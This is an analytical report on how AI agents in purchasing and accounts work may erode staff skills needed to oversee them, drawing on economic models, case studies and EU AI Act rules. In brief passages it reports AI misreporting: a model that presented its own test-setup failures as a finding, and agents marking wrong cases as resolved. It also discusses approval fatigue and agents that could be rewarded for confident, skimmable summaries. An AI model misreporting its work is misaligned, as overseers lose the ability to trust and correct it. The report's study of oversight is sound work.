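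Errors can also build up over time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had models edit documents and then reverse each edit. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again, which should reproduce the original ledger. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of about 25 per cent of the content across 52 fields of work. The damage was only 3 to 6 per cent after the first two edits, so anyone who checked only the early results would have greatly underestimated it. Newer models have replaced all three, but such gradual damage would be easy to miss even at a lower rate.

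Clerks are more likely to lose skill when an agent's errors look plausible. A clerk gets practice at solving problems when the system holds an invoice, but not when the agent wrongly marks one as resolved. AccComp's accountants stopped checking because their program really was reliable. A clerk could become just as complacent about an agent that makes frequent mistakes if nobody finds them.

### More of the exceptions, and more of the job

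Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices a month. Its ERP system matches 800, and two clerks settle the 200 exceptions, 100 each. The firm then adds an agent that resolves 180 of the exceptions, which leaves each clerk with ten. If the agent gets 5 per cent of its cases wrong, nine of the 180 are marked as resolved but contain errors. The clerks can find those errors only by investigating resolved cases again, and they now get a tenth of the practice they used to get.

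The higher the share of exceptions an agent resolves, the more likely its users are to lose skill. Much also depends on which cases it passes on. If it hands over cases it would have got wrong, the clerks get useful practice and fewer errors slip through. Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents' stated confidence distinguished their successes from their failures. This had generally improved in the customer-service test, but not in a broader test of research and problem-solving.

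Agents also cover more kinds of work than an ERP system, which finds mismatches but leaves clerks to settle them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a case study of an agent in a working ERP system, notes that the ERP software enforces some rules but leaves most of the business logic to the agent. Without an agent, clerks have to know that logic, and they learn it by settling exceptions.

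The wider range of tasks that AI agents can handle makes skill loss more likely, because several related skills can go unused at once. Employers also have a harder time protecting clerks by moving them to more difficult work. When an ERP system took over invoice matching, a clerk could move on to supplier disputes, but an agent may handle many of those as well.

### Explanations and drudgery

Agents have an advantage over ERP systems as teachers. An ERP system shows a warning icon, but a clerk can ask an agent why it questioned an invoice, ask again in simpler terms, and request a harder example. A firm could also set the agent to withhold its answer until a trainee has suggested one, much like the tutoring chatbot that did not harm students' exam results. Used this way, an agent could make missed skill formation less likely than it is with an ERP system, especially in an office where nobody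 has time to train newcomers.

However, staff may not ask for an explanation, just as AccComp's accountants rarely pressed F1. The explanation may also be wrong. In the October tests that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a trainee who didn't know better would have believed it.

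A newcomer could also learn something by watching an agent work, at least if it used the same screens as the staff. But Rana and Ivanov report that GPT-5.5 cost $17.65 per task when it used a browser and $5.28 when it wrote code to operate the ERP system. Firms therefore have a good reason to choose agents that write code, even though clerks can't easily follow their work.

Agents can also remove drudgery that teaches very little, such as comparing order numbers for the thousandth time. In SAP's article, Amy Hillcox of the Hackett Group, a consultancy, predicts that procurement staff will use the time saved to negotiate with suppliers. If they do, they may gain skill.

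So far, the evidence that AI agents in procurement and administration differ from earlier systems is weak. BCG's respondents reported faster work and less manual effort more often than better results in negotiations. An executive at a car manufacturer said the company couldn't turn the time it saved into money until it redesigned its whole procurement process. An employer may also use the saved time to cut staff or give each clerk more approvals to click through.

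### Software that keeps changing

AccComp's vendor updated its program when the law changed, but AI companies replace their models much more often. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 and had tested both models' successors by November. At the conference Will covered, Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said that AI is more like a utility than a capital investment, and that many tools had improved dramatically within a year.

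Frequent changes make it harder to stay competent at overseeing an agent. Staff who know less about a task can partly compensate by knowing the software well, as Orellana found, but that knowledge may be out of date after the next update. A clerk who has learned that the agent misreads credit notes may keep checking those while the new version makes a different mistake. Improvements can also reduce practice without anyone intending it, if a better model stops passing on cases that used to reach the clerk.

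An organisation can slow this down by choosing when to change models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, uses only specific models, partly so that its staff know what to expect from them.

### Going back to manual work

In one way, an agent is easier to remove than an ERP system, because it usually works on top of one and uses the same orders and invoices as the staff. If the firm switches the agent off, the ERP system can still match the easy invoices and send the exceptions to a person. AccComp, by contrast, had to move its calculations to Excel because it had retired the program that did them.

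But the firm also needs people who can do the work. In the example above, the two clerks would go from 20 exceptions a month back to 200, and they might have forgotten how to settle some. If the firm had kept only one clerk, that clerk would handle twice as many as each did before the agent arrived. The agent's emails and logs would help the clerks reconstruct what it did in past cases. AccComp's accountants worked out depreciation formulas from old files, but the agent's past cases might not follow any consistent method.

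BCG advises companies to redesign their processes around agents instead of adding agents to the old ones. This may well save more money, but it can also remove the manual process staff would return to. So the option of returning to manual work protects skill only if the firm keeps both the process and enough people who still practise it.

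## Which findings should hold for AI agents?

A finding about how older software affected skill should hold for AI agents if its cause is still present. Agents differ from ERP systems in many ways, but a difference matters for this prediction only if it removes that cause.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* explains this test with an HIV-prevention programme. In Kenya, teenagers learned from a ten-minute video and some statistics that older men were more likely to have HIV. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 per cent. Rwanda's government asked whether the programme would work there too. J-PAL, a research centre that tests social programmes, found that most Rwandan girls already knew older men were riskier, so it advised against the programme. By contrast, teaching matched to each child's level had helped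 in Kenya and India and also worked in Chicago, because many pupils in all three places had fallen behind the level of their lessons.

The test has a weakness that Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, calls the extrapolator's circle. To be sure that a mechanism operates in a new setting, researchers may need to know so much about that setting that they could observe the effect directly and ignore the old study. One proposed solution is to compare only the late stages of the mechanism, which any effect must pass through. For skill erosion, practice is a natural late stage to compare, since experienced clerks are unlikely to forget how to settle disputes while they still settle many and find out whether they were right. A firm can count those disputes a month after it installs an agent, long before the clerks' skills would fade. The verdicts below are still forecasts, because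 Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much with effects that haven't happened yet, at least when researchers use only the statistics that economists prefer.

### Six findings, six verdicts

Dillender and Forsythe found that American employers who added software to an office job also asked for more education and experience. The likely reason is that the software took over easier tasks and employers added harder ones. An agent can take over some of the harder ones too, so this finding should hold only if agents leave enough difficult work and managers give it to clerks. Catrinescu (2026) reports in *The Capability Transfer* that entry-level advertisements on the job site Indeed fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7 per cent. That suggests demand for experience, but it is a change in which jobs employers advertise, not in what they ask for in the same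 job. The prediction about agents would be wrong if job requirements rose or fell in the same way however much difficult work the agents left.

ERP systems made information easier for plant managers to get, so they had less need to ask head office. An agent can do the same, for example by telling a site manager which orders a late delivery will affect. But head office can also use agents to apply its own rules at every site and to answer far more questions than its staff could. In the model that Bloom and colleagues used, decisions move up when it is easier to get answers from head office. Local managers should therefore gain authority only if they control the agent's settings. This prediction would be wrong if a survey like the one of plant managers showed that local managers' authority changed in the same way whoever controlled the agent.

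The loss of skill at AccComp is likely to recur with AI agents. Its accountants stopped paying attention because they seldom saw their program fail, and they stopped practising because it did the work. Agents make more mistakes than that program did, but only the mistakes that clerks notice will keep them alert. This prediction would be wrong if clerks tested without the agent after several years of use did as well as before. Practising on simulations might produce that result, if clerks used them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI can generate realistic, personalised simulations that teach far more efficiently than ordinary work does.

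Customer-support staff seem to have learned from an assistant's suggestions, since their speed during outages improved the longer they had used it. They chose whether to send each suggestion and soon saw how the customer reacted. This finding is unlikely to hold for a newcomer whose agent writes to the supplier, reads the reply and closes the case, because the newcomer neither makes the choices nor sees the reactions. Having the newcomer approve the agent's work wouldn't restore much of that learning unless they first formed their own view of the case. This prediction would be wrong if newcomers who had only supervised an agent could settle disputes alone as well as those who had done the work.

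At the bank that switched to images of cheques, managers narrowed the jobs on one floor and broadened those on another. Managers' choices are likely to matter at least as much with agents, because a firm can set the same agent to suggest, prepare or act. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, also thinks that managers' choices largely determine AI's effect on workers. But he expects many firms to automate, because cutting staff saves money soonest. Braverman would have predicted something similar. The claim that managers' choices matter this much would be wrong if clerks' jobs turned out much the same at firms that divided the work differently.

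Canada's government cut its pay advisors before its new payroll system, Phoenix, worked, and then had too few experienced people to correct the errors. Firms that cut their experts before they have shown that an agent can do the work are likely to have the same problem, since people still have to find and fix agents' mistakes. Agents are improving much faster than Phoenix did, so some of these firms may avoid it. This prediction would be wrong if firms that cut early had no more errors or repair costs than firms that waited.

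| Finding | Mechanism | Verdict for agents | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs broaden and demand more education | Software takes easier tasks; employers add harder ones | Conditional on difficult work remaining in clerks' jobs | Requirements change the same way however much difficult work remains |
| Local managers gain authority | They get information more cheaply | Conditional on local control of the agent | Authority changes the same way whoever controls the agent |
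| Long reliance on reliable software erodes skill unnoticed | People see few errors and stop practising | Likely | Clerks do as well as ever without the agent after years of use |
| Novices learn from suggestions | They choose a response and see the result | Unlikely if the agent completes the case | Newcomers who only supervise do as well alone as those who did the work |
| Managers' division of work decides the outcome | The same software allows different jobs | Likely | Jobs come out alike however managers divide the work |
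| Cutting experts early is costly | Experts leave before the software can replace them | Likely | Early cutters have no more errors or repair costs |

### The cases that earlier software left to people

AI agents differ from earlier enterprise software mainly in that they can resolve exceptions. Suppose a firm employs ten clerks and receives 10,000 invoices a month. For 1,000 of them, the order, delivery note and invoice don't match, and someone has to work out why. The firm first installs an ERP system, and later adds an agent that resolves nine in ten of these exceptions.

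| | Invoices each clerk handles in a month | Disagreements each clerk judges in a month |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,000 | 100 |
| With an ERP system | 100 | 100 |
| With an ERP system and an agent | 10 | 10 |

The ERP system took over 90 per cent of the invoices but none of the disagreements. The agent takes over only another 9 per cent of the invoices, but these include 90 per cent of the disagreements. A firm that looked at the number of invoices would think the agent had changed much less than the ERP system did. (Comparing documents by hand takes some judgement too, so the ERP system did remove a little practice.)

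If the agent can identify the cases it can't handle, the ten that reach each clerk will also be the hardest, so a newcomer will have no easy ones to learn on. If becoming competent takes about 1,200 exceptions, a newcomer needs a year with the ERP system and ten years with the agent. The firm could send all 100 remaining cases to one clerk, who would get as much practice as before, but the firm would then depend on that one person.

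Catrinescu builds this problem into a model of a whole firm, extending earlier work by Caosun and Aral on how a single worker loses skill. Catrinescu assumes that people acquire senior-level judgement only by doing work unaided, with something at stake. As AI covers more tasks, juniors have less and less of the work that could make them seniors. Output suffers very little at first because the existing seniors remain. In the main scenario, from 2032 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs, but the loss of output reaches only 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI doesn't cover falls much sooner, by about 41 per cent by 2035.

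These dates are too uncertain to take literally, because they depend on how fast AI learns the judgement that seniors now supply, and Catrinescu had no measured rate for that. The assumption about unaided work also seems too strict, since the support staff apparently learned while an assistant was helping them. But they still held the conversations themselves, which a clerk doesn't do when an agent resolves the dispute. The more useful lesson is that annual output would be a late warning of lost expertise, as it was at AccComp.

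### Agents that advise and agents that act

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models what happens when AI can both do the work and give advice. As in the model Bloom and colleagues used, workers pass exceptions to more knowledgeable people, here called solvers.

Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is also the share of problems they can solve alone. A worker who is stuck asks a solver, and each request takes up *h* of the solver's time, where 1 is the time a worker spends on one problem. A solver can therefore support this many workers:

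*n = 1/(h(1 − z))*

When *h* is one half, a solver can support about 3.5 workers who each solve 42.5 per cent of problems alone, or about 13 who each solve 85 per cent.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and assume computing power is plentiful compared with people's time. An autonomous agent can act as a worker or a solver, while a non-autonomous one can only advise.

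The effects depend on how capable the AI is. If it is about as capable as the workers were, it takes over routine work and pushes some people into solving harder problems. The best solvers switch to supporting AI, so the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable people. If the AI is about as capable as the solvers were, it pushes some of them into routine work.

The table gives earnings calculated from the model's formulas. It uses values from one of the model's illustrations, in which *h* is one half, the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, and people are spread evenly across the scale of knowledge. A solved problem is worth 1.

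| Person | Before AI | AI that can act alone | AI that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Knows as much as the AI | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Can solve everything | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they no longer need to pay for a person's help. The most knowledgeable people gain most from AI that acts alone, because they can use it for routine work. This kind of AI also produces more in total, so firms have a reason to prefer it. Ide and Talamàs warn that studies of AI assistants may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of autonomous agents.

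This could explain why AI seems to help novices in some studies and take their jobs in others. Garicano argues that the support company chose to use AI to assist workers, while many other employers chose to automate. American payroll figures that Catrinescu cites are consistent with this. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The decline was concentrated where AI automates work, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The figures can't rule out other causes, however, and the OECD thinks language models have played only a limited part in young people's difficulties.

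The model assumes that people's knowledge is fixed, so nobody learns from practice or forgets without it. A clerk whom AI pushes into harder work is assumed to have the knowledge for it already. This matters for oversight because the model can predict who will do which work next year, but not whether anyone will be able to do it in twenty years.

It also assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem knows this and asks for help. Real agents sometimes mark a case as resolved when it isn't. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, ask how many agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. In the illustration, an expert supports 13 agents because they need help with only 15 per cent of cases. If the expert also checks every case the agents say they have solved, and each check takes a tenth of the time a worker spends on a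 problem, the number falls to about six. Firms that allow time only for the cases agents pass on will therefore overestimate how many agents one person can oversee.

In an extension of the model, there is more computing power than work for it to do. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people deal with the problems it can't solve. Nobody in the model has to train their successors.

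### Who would pay for training?

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask when it is still profitable for an employer to train a beginner. Kim (2026) writes in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* that Garicano and Rayo assume apprentices can't afford to pay for their training and can't simply promise to pay later. Apprentices instead do menial work for less than it is worth in exchange for training, and employers prolong the training to get more of that work.

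AI weakens this bargain by doing the menial work almost free, which leaves a beginner with less to offer. It can also strengthen the bargain by making fully trained people more productive, so there is more worth learning. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects using the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it altogether.

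A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained clerk produces *K* a year, and a trainee can leave at any time and earn whatever he is already able to produce. During training the employer keeps his output, so he stays only because he will know more at the end. People discount future income at a rate *r*. With *t* years of training left, he will stay as long as his current output is no more than *Ke^(−rt)*. The employer teaches him as much as it can without giving him a reason to leave. If training lasts *T* years, the employer's total gain, valued at the start, is:

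*KTe^(−rT)*

This is largest when *T* is 1/*r*, and the trainee starts by producing *K/e*, about 37 per cent of what an expert produces. If AI alone produces less than that, the best plan doesn't change. If AI produces more, nobody will pay for a trainee at that level, so training has to start at a higher output and end sooner. The table uses a discount rate of 20 per cent.

| AI alone produces | Trained clerk with AI produces | Ratio | Length of training | Employer's gain |
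|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 | 5 years | $184,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $173,000 |
| $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| $80,000 | $240,000 | 3 | 5 years | $441,000 |

If a trainee costs an employer $100,000 to take on, the employer will stop training when AI alone produces $80,000 and an expert produces only $100,000. It will keep training if AI also makes the expert much more productive. So a ratio below *e* is a warning sign, but doesn't mean training stops at once.

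The model fits law firms better than accounts offices. A young lawyer can take knowledge of contract law to a rival firm, but a clerk's knowledge of which local suppliers overcharge is worth little elsewhere, so an employer can teach it with less fear of losing the clerk. The model also counts only what a trained person produces. A firm might sensibly train someone who produces little more than the agent does, if that person can catch an error that would cost the firm a million dollars.

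In *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent essay, Garicano describes a "supervision threshold". People whose skill is below it compete with AI and can't supervise it, while people above it can use AI to do far more. The threshold rises as AI improves, so a clerk could fall below it without losing any skill.

Counting entry-level jobs isn't enough to show whether newcomers are still learning. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models newcomers who pick up the skills of the expert they work beside. When automation lets the best experts manage with fewer juniors, some juniors go to weaker experts instead and later become weaker teachers. Output rises at first, but growth can slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The opposite can happen if automation saves the best experts so much time that they take on more work and more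 juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence points towards the harmful effect, but acknowledges that this evidence doesn't yet show where the affected juniors go.

### Could the comparison mislead?

Agents may make the old skills obsolete, which is one reason to doubt the whole comparison. Few people now worry that accounts clerks have become slower at adding columns of figures. If agents become better than clerks at settling disputes, losing that skill might matter just as little.

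Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of 1,000 exceptions wrong and a clerk gets 5 per cent wrong. If the clerk redoes every case and her answers replace the agent's, the firm ends up with about 50 errors instead of 10. On these figures, paying to keep her in practice so that she can overrule the agent looks like a waste.

But the clerk can be useful without being better than the agent. If the two make mistakes on different cases, they will disagree on about 59 of the 1,000, and nearly all of the agent's ten errors will be among them. A careful second look at those 59 could remove most of the errors. This works only if the clerk can still reach her own answer. If she learned everything she knows from the agent, she will tend to make the same mistakes, and the two will agree when both are wrong.

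*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that senior staff will still need deep expertise even if AI does the routine work. People have traditionally built that expertise by struggling with routine work, explaining their reasoning and correcting their errors. So a junior skill isn't always obsolete just because nobody needs its output any more.

Agents may also need people to keep producing new knowledge. Much of the coding knowledge used to train the first models came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Catrinescu, the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models, and fewer public questions don't prove that programmers know less. AI companies may also find other sources. But if clerks stop settling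 new kinds of dispute, future agents will have fewer good examples to learn from.

The comparison could also be too reassuring. ERP systems automated work that someone could write down as rules. In *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) distinguishes the explicit knowledge behind such work from tacit knowledge, which people often pick up through practice and can't fully put into words. Ide and Talamàs treat AI's ability to do office work that depends on tacit knowledge as its main difference from enterprise software. Accounting clerks' pay rose partly because computers left them the work that was hard to write down as rules, such as finding out why an account doesn't balance. If agents do that work too, we can learn little from the history of ERP systems about what will be left for clerks.

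This objection is a good reason to distrust the findings about upskilling, but a weaker reason to distrust those about lost skill. AccComp's program followed written tax rules, and the accountants still lost much of the judgement they had built up by applying them. CleverLoan learned partly from repayment data instead of fixed rules, and it took over a decision that had depended on years of knowing customers. If people lose skill when software does only the part of a job that someone can write down, they should lose at least as much when it also does the part that no one can.

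The loss of skill will matter more for some tasks than for others. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and undo it. A firm can check a payment against the contract price without much expertise and recover an overpayment with a credit note. It may take years to discover that an agent chose the wrong supplier for a critical part, and by then the firm may have no other supplier. A firm can probably live with clerks forgetting how to match invoices, but it has much more to lose if its buyers forget how to judge a supplier.

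## How can organisations keep people competent to oversee agents?

Oversight competence is the ability to notice when an agent's output is wrong, explain why, correct it, and do the task without the agent if necessary. People keep this ability by practising the work, and an agent takes much of that practice away. Psychologists described the same problem in automated factories more than forty years ago.

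### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails. The operator therefore has to step in when something unusual has happened and the work is hardest, after a long time without practice. Better automation fails less often, so the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

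*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this irony also applies to AI agents. People who use an agent have to oversee it while doing their own work, and the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can properly review them. Many agents also stop to ask for permission, and people who get many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

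Suppose an agent handles 60 invoices a day and asks a clerk to approve three actions on each. She would spend six hours a day on approvals if each took two minutes, but only one hour if each took 20 seconds. Much of the firm's saving therefore depends on her not checking each request closely.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, later training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

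They sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than their evidence. Much of that evidence is about people who used AI to write or code, and some is programmers' own accounts of how tedious it is to supervise an agent. This supports their claim about attention better than their claim that people lose skill by overseeing an agent. A more likely cause is that people no longer do the work themselves.

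One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, and people may still manage it.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

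A firm can't keep its staff in practice at everything they used to do, and it has no reason to. A skill is worth keeping if people would need it to detect, explain or correct a type of error that someone is still accountable for. If nobody can detect the error, the firm will pay the wrong amount or file the wrong return. If someone detects it but can't explain it, the firm won't know which other cases have the same fault. If nobody can correct it, the firm will have to buy help, as AccComp did from its old vendor.

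The table applies this test to some of the work in a purchasing office.

| Skill | Who needs it once the firm has an agent? |
|---|---|
| Adding up an invoice | Nobody, because simple software can check the total |
| Finding out why an invoice and a delivery disagree | Anyone who answers for payments |
| Judging whether a supplier can deliver a critical part | Anyone who answers for the contract; mistakes are slow to appear and hard to undo |
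| Posting a payment by hand | Enough people to keep the office running if the agent stops |

A second agent may be an unreliable substitute for a human checker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same cases, and that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. A fixed rule that checks a total avoids this weakness, but it can't judge a supplier.

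### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on the competence of people who work with AI. As of December 2026, only the weakest applies.

Article 4 covers every organisation that develops AI systems or uses them at work. It has applied since February 2025, and originally required them to ensure their staff had enough "AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this requirement in July 2026. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had proposed dropping organisations' duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this form.

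AI literacy also differs from competence at the task. The Act's definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. A clerk could know a lot about how language models fail and still be unable to settle a dispute with a supplier.

The other two articles are stricter, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with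 "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include most high-risk office uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

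Annex III leaves out much of the work in a purchasing office. The table follows the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May.

| What the agent does | Normally high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches and pays suppliers' invoices | No | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Assesses a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No | It evaluates a company, not a person |
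| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Selects job applicants or evaluates employees | Yes | Annex III lists both |
| Decides who qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes | Annex III lists it |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so an organisation can't avoid the category just by having a person approve each decision. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid it either, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system. Systems for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, are exempt as long as they don't profile people.

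The German bank's CleverLoan system would probably count as high-risk, because it decided on loans to individuals. Article 14 would then require its developer, where appropriate, to enable an overseer to override a decision. That wouldn't necessarily restore the loan consultants' authority, because the bank could assign oversight to a few specialists at head office.

So the strictest rules don't cover the accounts clerk whose agent pays suppliers, although the evidence from AccComp suggests that such clerks could easily lose their skills. Even where Article 26 applies, it doesn't explain how to test or maintain competence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms often point to an organisation chart as if it were enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation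 bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on developers and neglects causes of this bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it.

The Act lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection, so a union could try to negotiate paid time for staff to practise without the agent.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe by putting a person nominally in charge, and they let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility.

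Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an agency would have to justify its use of the system, and the public would have a chance to review and approve it. Green also wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works.

Public approval makes sense for a system that decides who gets benefits, but hardly for one that pays a private firm's invoices. The demand for evidence makes sense for both. A firm that justifies giving an agent more freedom by saying its clerks will catch the errors should first find out whether they do. Green's argument isn't a reason to remove the clerks, since an agent doesn't become more accurate when nobody checks it.

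### Practising without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures that could keep overseers competent. They draw on research in several fields but did not test the measures. The table covers seven that suit a purchasing or accounts office, though the evidence for them comes mostly from other kinds of work.

| Measure | Main cost | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular manual work | Time spent on cases the agent could settle | Other fields only: aviation and medicine |
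| Rotation | Less specialised staff | Other fields only: medicine, with mixed results |
| Judging before seeing the agent's answer | A full judgement on each case | Other fields only: short experiments |
| Compulsory training with tests | Staff time | AccComp's recovery, alongside other measures |
| Several experts instead of one | Less practice for each expert | AccComp's loss of its key user |
| Staged work for juniors | Slower work and a mentor's time | Other fields only: school mathematics |
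| Rehearsed withdrawal of the agent | Delays on the day | Unplanned outages in customer support |

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. In the earlier example of an office with ten clerks, the agent left each clerk only ten exceptions a month. The firm could double their practice by picking another 100 cases a month at random for the clerks to settle by hand. At 20 minutes a case, this would take about 33 hours a month, or a fifth of one full-time job. The random sample would include some easy cases, and the firm could compare the clerks' answers with the agent's.

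*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If office work is similar, clerks should spend their practice time working out why documents disagree rather than typing in payments.

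But manual work may not be enough to keep people competent. The Polish doctors who seemed to get worse were still doing plenty of colonoscopies without AI. If the decline was real, they probably needed something other than more cases, such as quick feedback on what they had missed. A clerk who settles ten extra disputes should likewise find out whether she got them right.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with the agent and without it. It should reduce fatigue and stop anyone from relying on the agent for too long. The colonoscopy studies are the closest thing to a test of this. Only the Polish doctors, who used AI on some days and not on others, seemed to get worse. This suggests that a month at a time without the agent may work better than alternate days, but two small studies aren't enough to be sure. A drawback in purchasing is that clerks who keep moving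 never learn which suppliers tend to overcharge.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

A firm can also have clerks write down their own answer before they see the agent's. People who see a recommendation first tend to agree with it. A clerk who has already decided that the supplier should pay for four broken chairs is more likely to notice that the agent has blamed the warehouse.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people making choices about the nutrition of meals. The designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff who can choose their own settings will probably turn this one off.

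If clerks judge every case first, the agent saves hardly any labour. The firm could require this only for large purchases and a random sample of the rest. Asking clerks a question before each important approval, such as what assumption it depends on, takes less time. But they can learn to answer such a question without thinking, which is harder to do when they have to judge the whole case.

Work targets can undo the benefit. Clerks whose manager judges them by how many cases they approve in an hour have a good reason to write down the first answer that comes to mind. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding careful checking and removing targets that discourage it. They also suggest that the person who approves an action should not be someone who benefits from it, such as the manager whose department wants the goods.

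### Training, tests and more than one expert

AccComp made outside training compulsory only after things had gone wrong. Its accountants then became more skilled, but they were also doing the work by hand again, so the training may not have been the main reason.

A useful test would have clerks settle a few mismatches without the agent, not just answer questions about the rules. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, and an office could test its clerks on old cases whose outcome it knows. This would take perhaps half a day per clerk each year. The firm should decide beforehand what will happen to those who do badly. If they are given more practice, people have less reason to hide what they have forgotten.

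AccComp also relied on a single "key user", who left soon after the switch. If an expert has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, a firm with one expert has the same chance of losing its expertise. With two experts who decide independently, the chance that both leave in the same year is 1 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, because a decision that drives one expert away may well push the other to leave too.

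A second expert also halves the practice each one gets. If the agent leaves 100 exceptions a month, two experts would handle 50 each. At most firms that should be enough to keep an experienced person in practice, so the second expert is worth having. With ten exceptions a month, the firm would also need to give both experts cases to handle manually or old cases to practise on.

### Staged work for juniors

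Newcomers have to learn the skills that experienced clerks already have. A firm could start a newcomer on settling cases by hand, with a colleague checking the answers. The newcomer would then settle each case before seeing what the agent would have done. After that, they would review the agent's finished cases, and only later oversee it alone. They should have to pass a test before each move, however long they have been in the job.

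The best evidence for withholding the answer at first comes from the tutoring chatbot that did not harm students' exam results, but this evidence doesn't show that a newcomer can learn to oversee an agent this way.

Training a newcomer takes considerable time. If becoming competent takes 1,200 exceptions, as in the earlier example, a newcomer must handle 100 a month to finish in a year, which is as many as the extra manual cases for all ten clerks combined. At 40 minutes each, they would take about 67 hours a month, plus a mentor's time. The firm might reduce the burden by using old cases, which don't hold up any payments, but a newcomer can't call the warehouse to check a delivery from three years ago.

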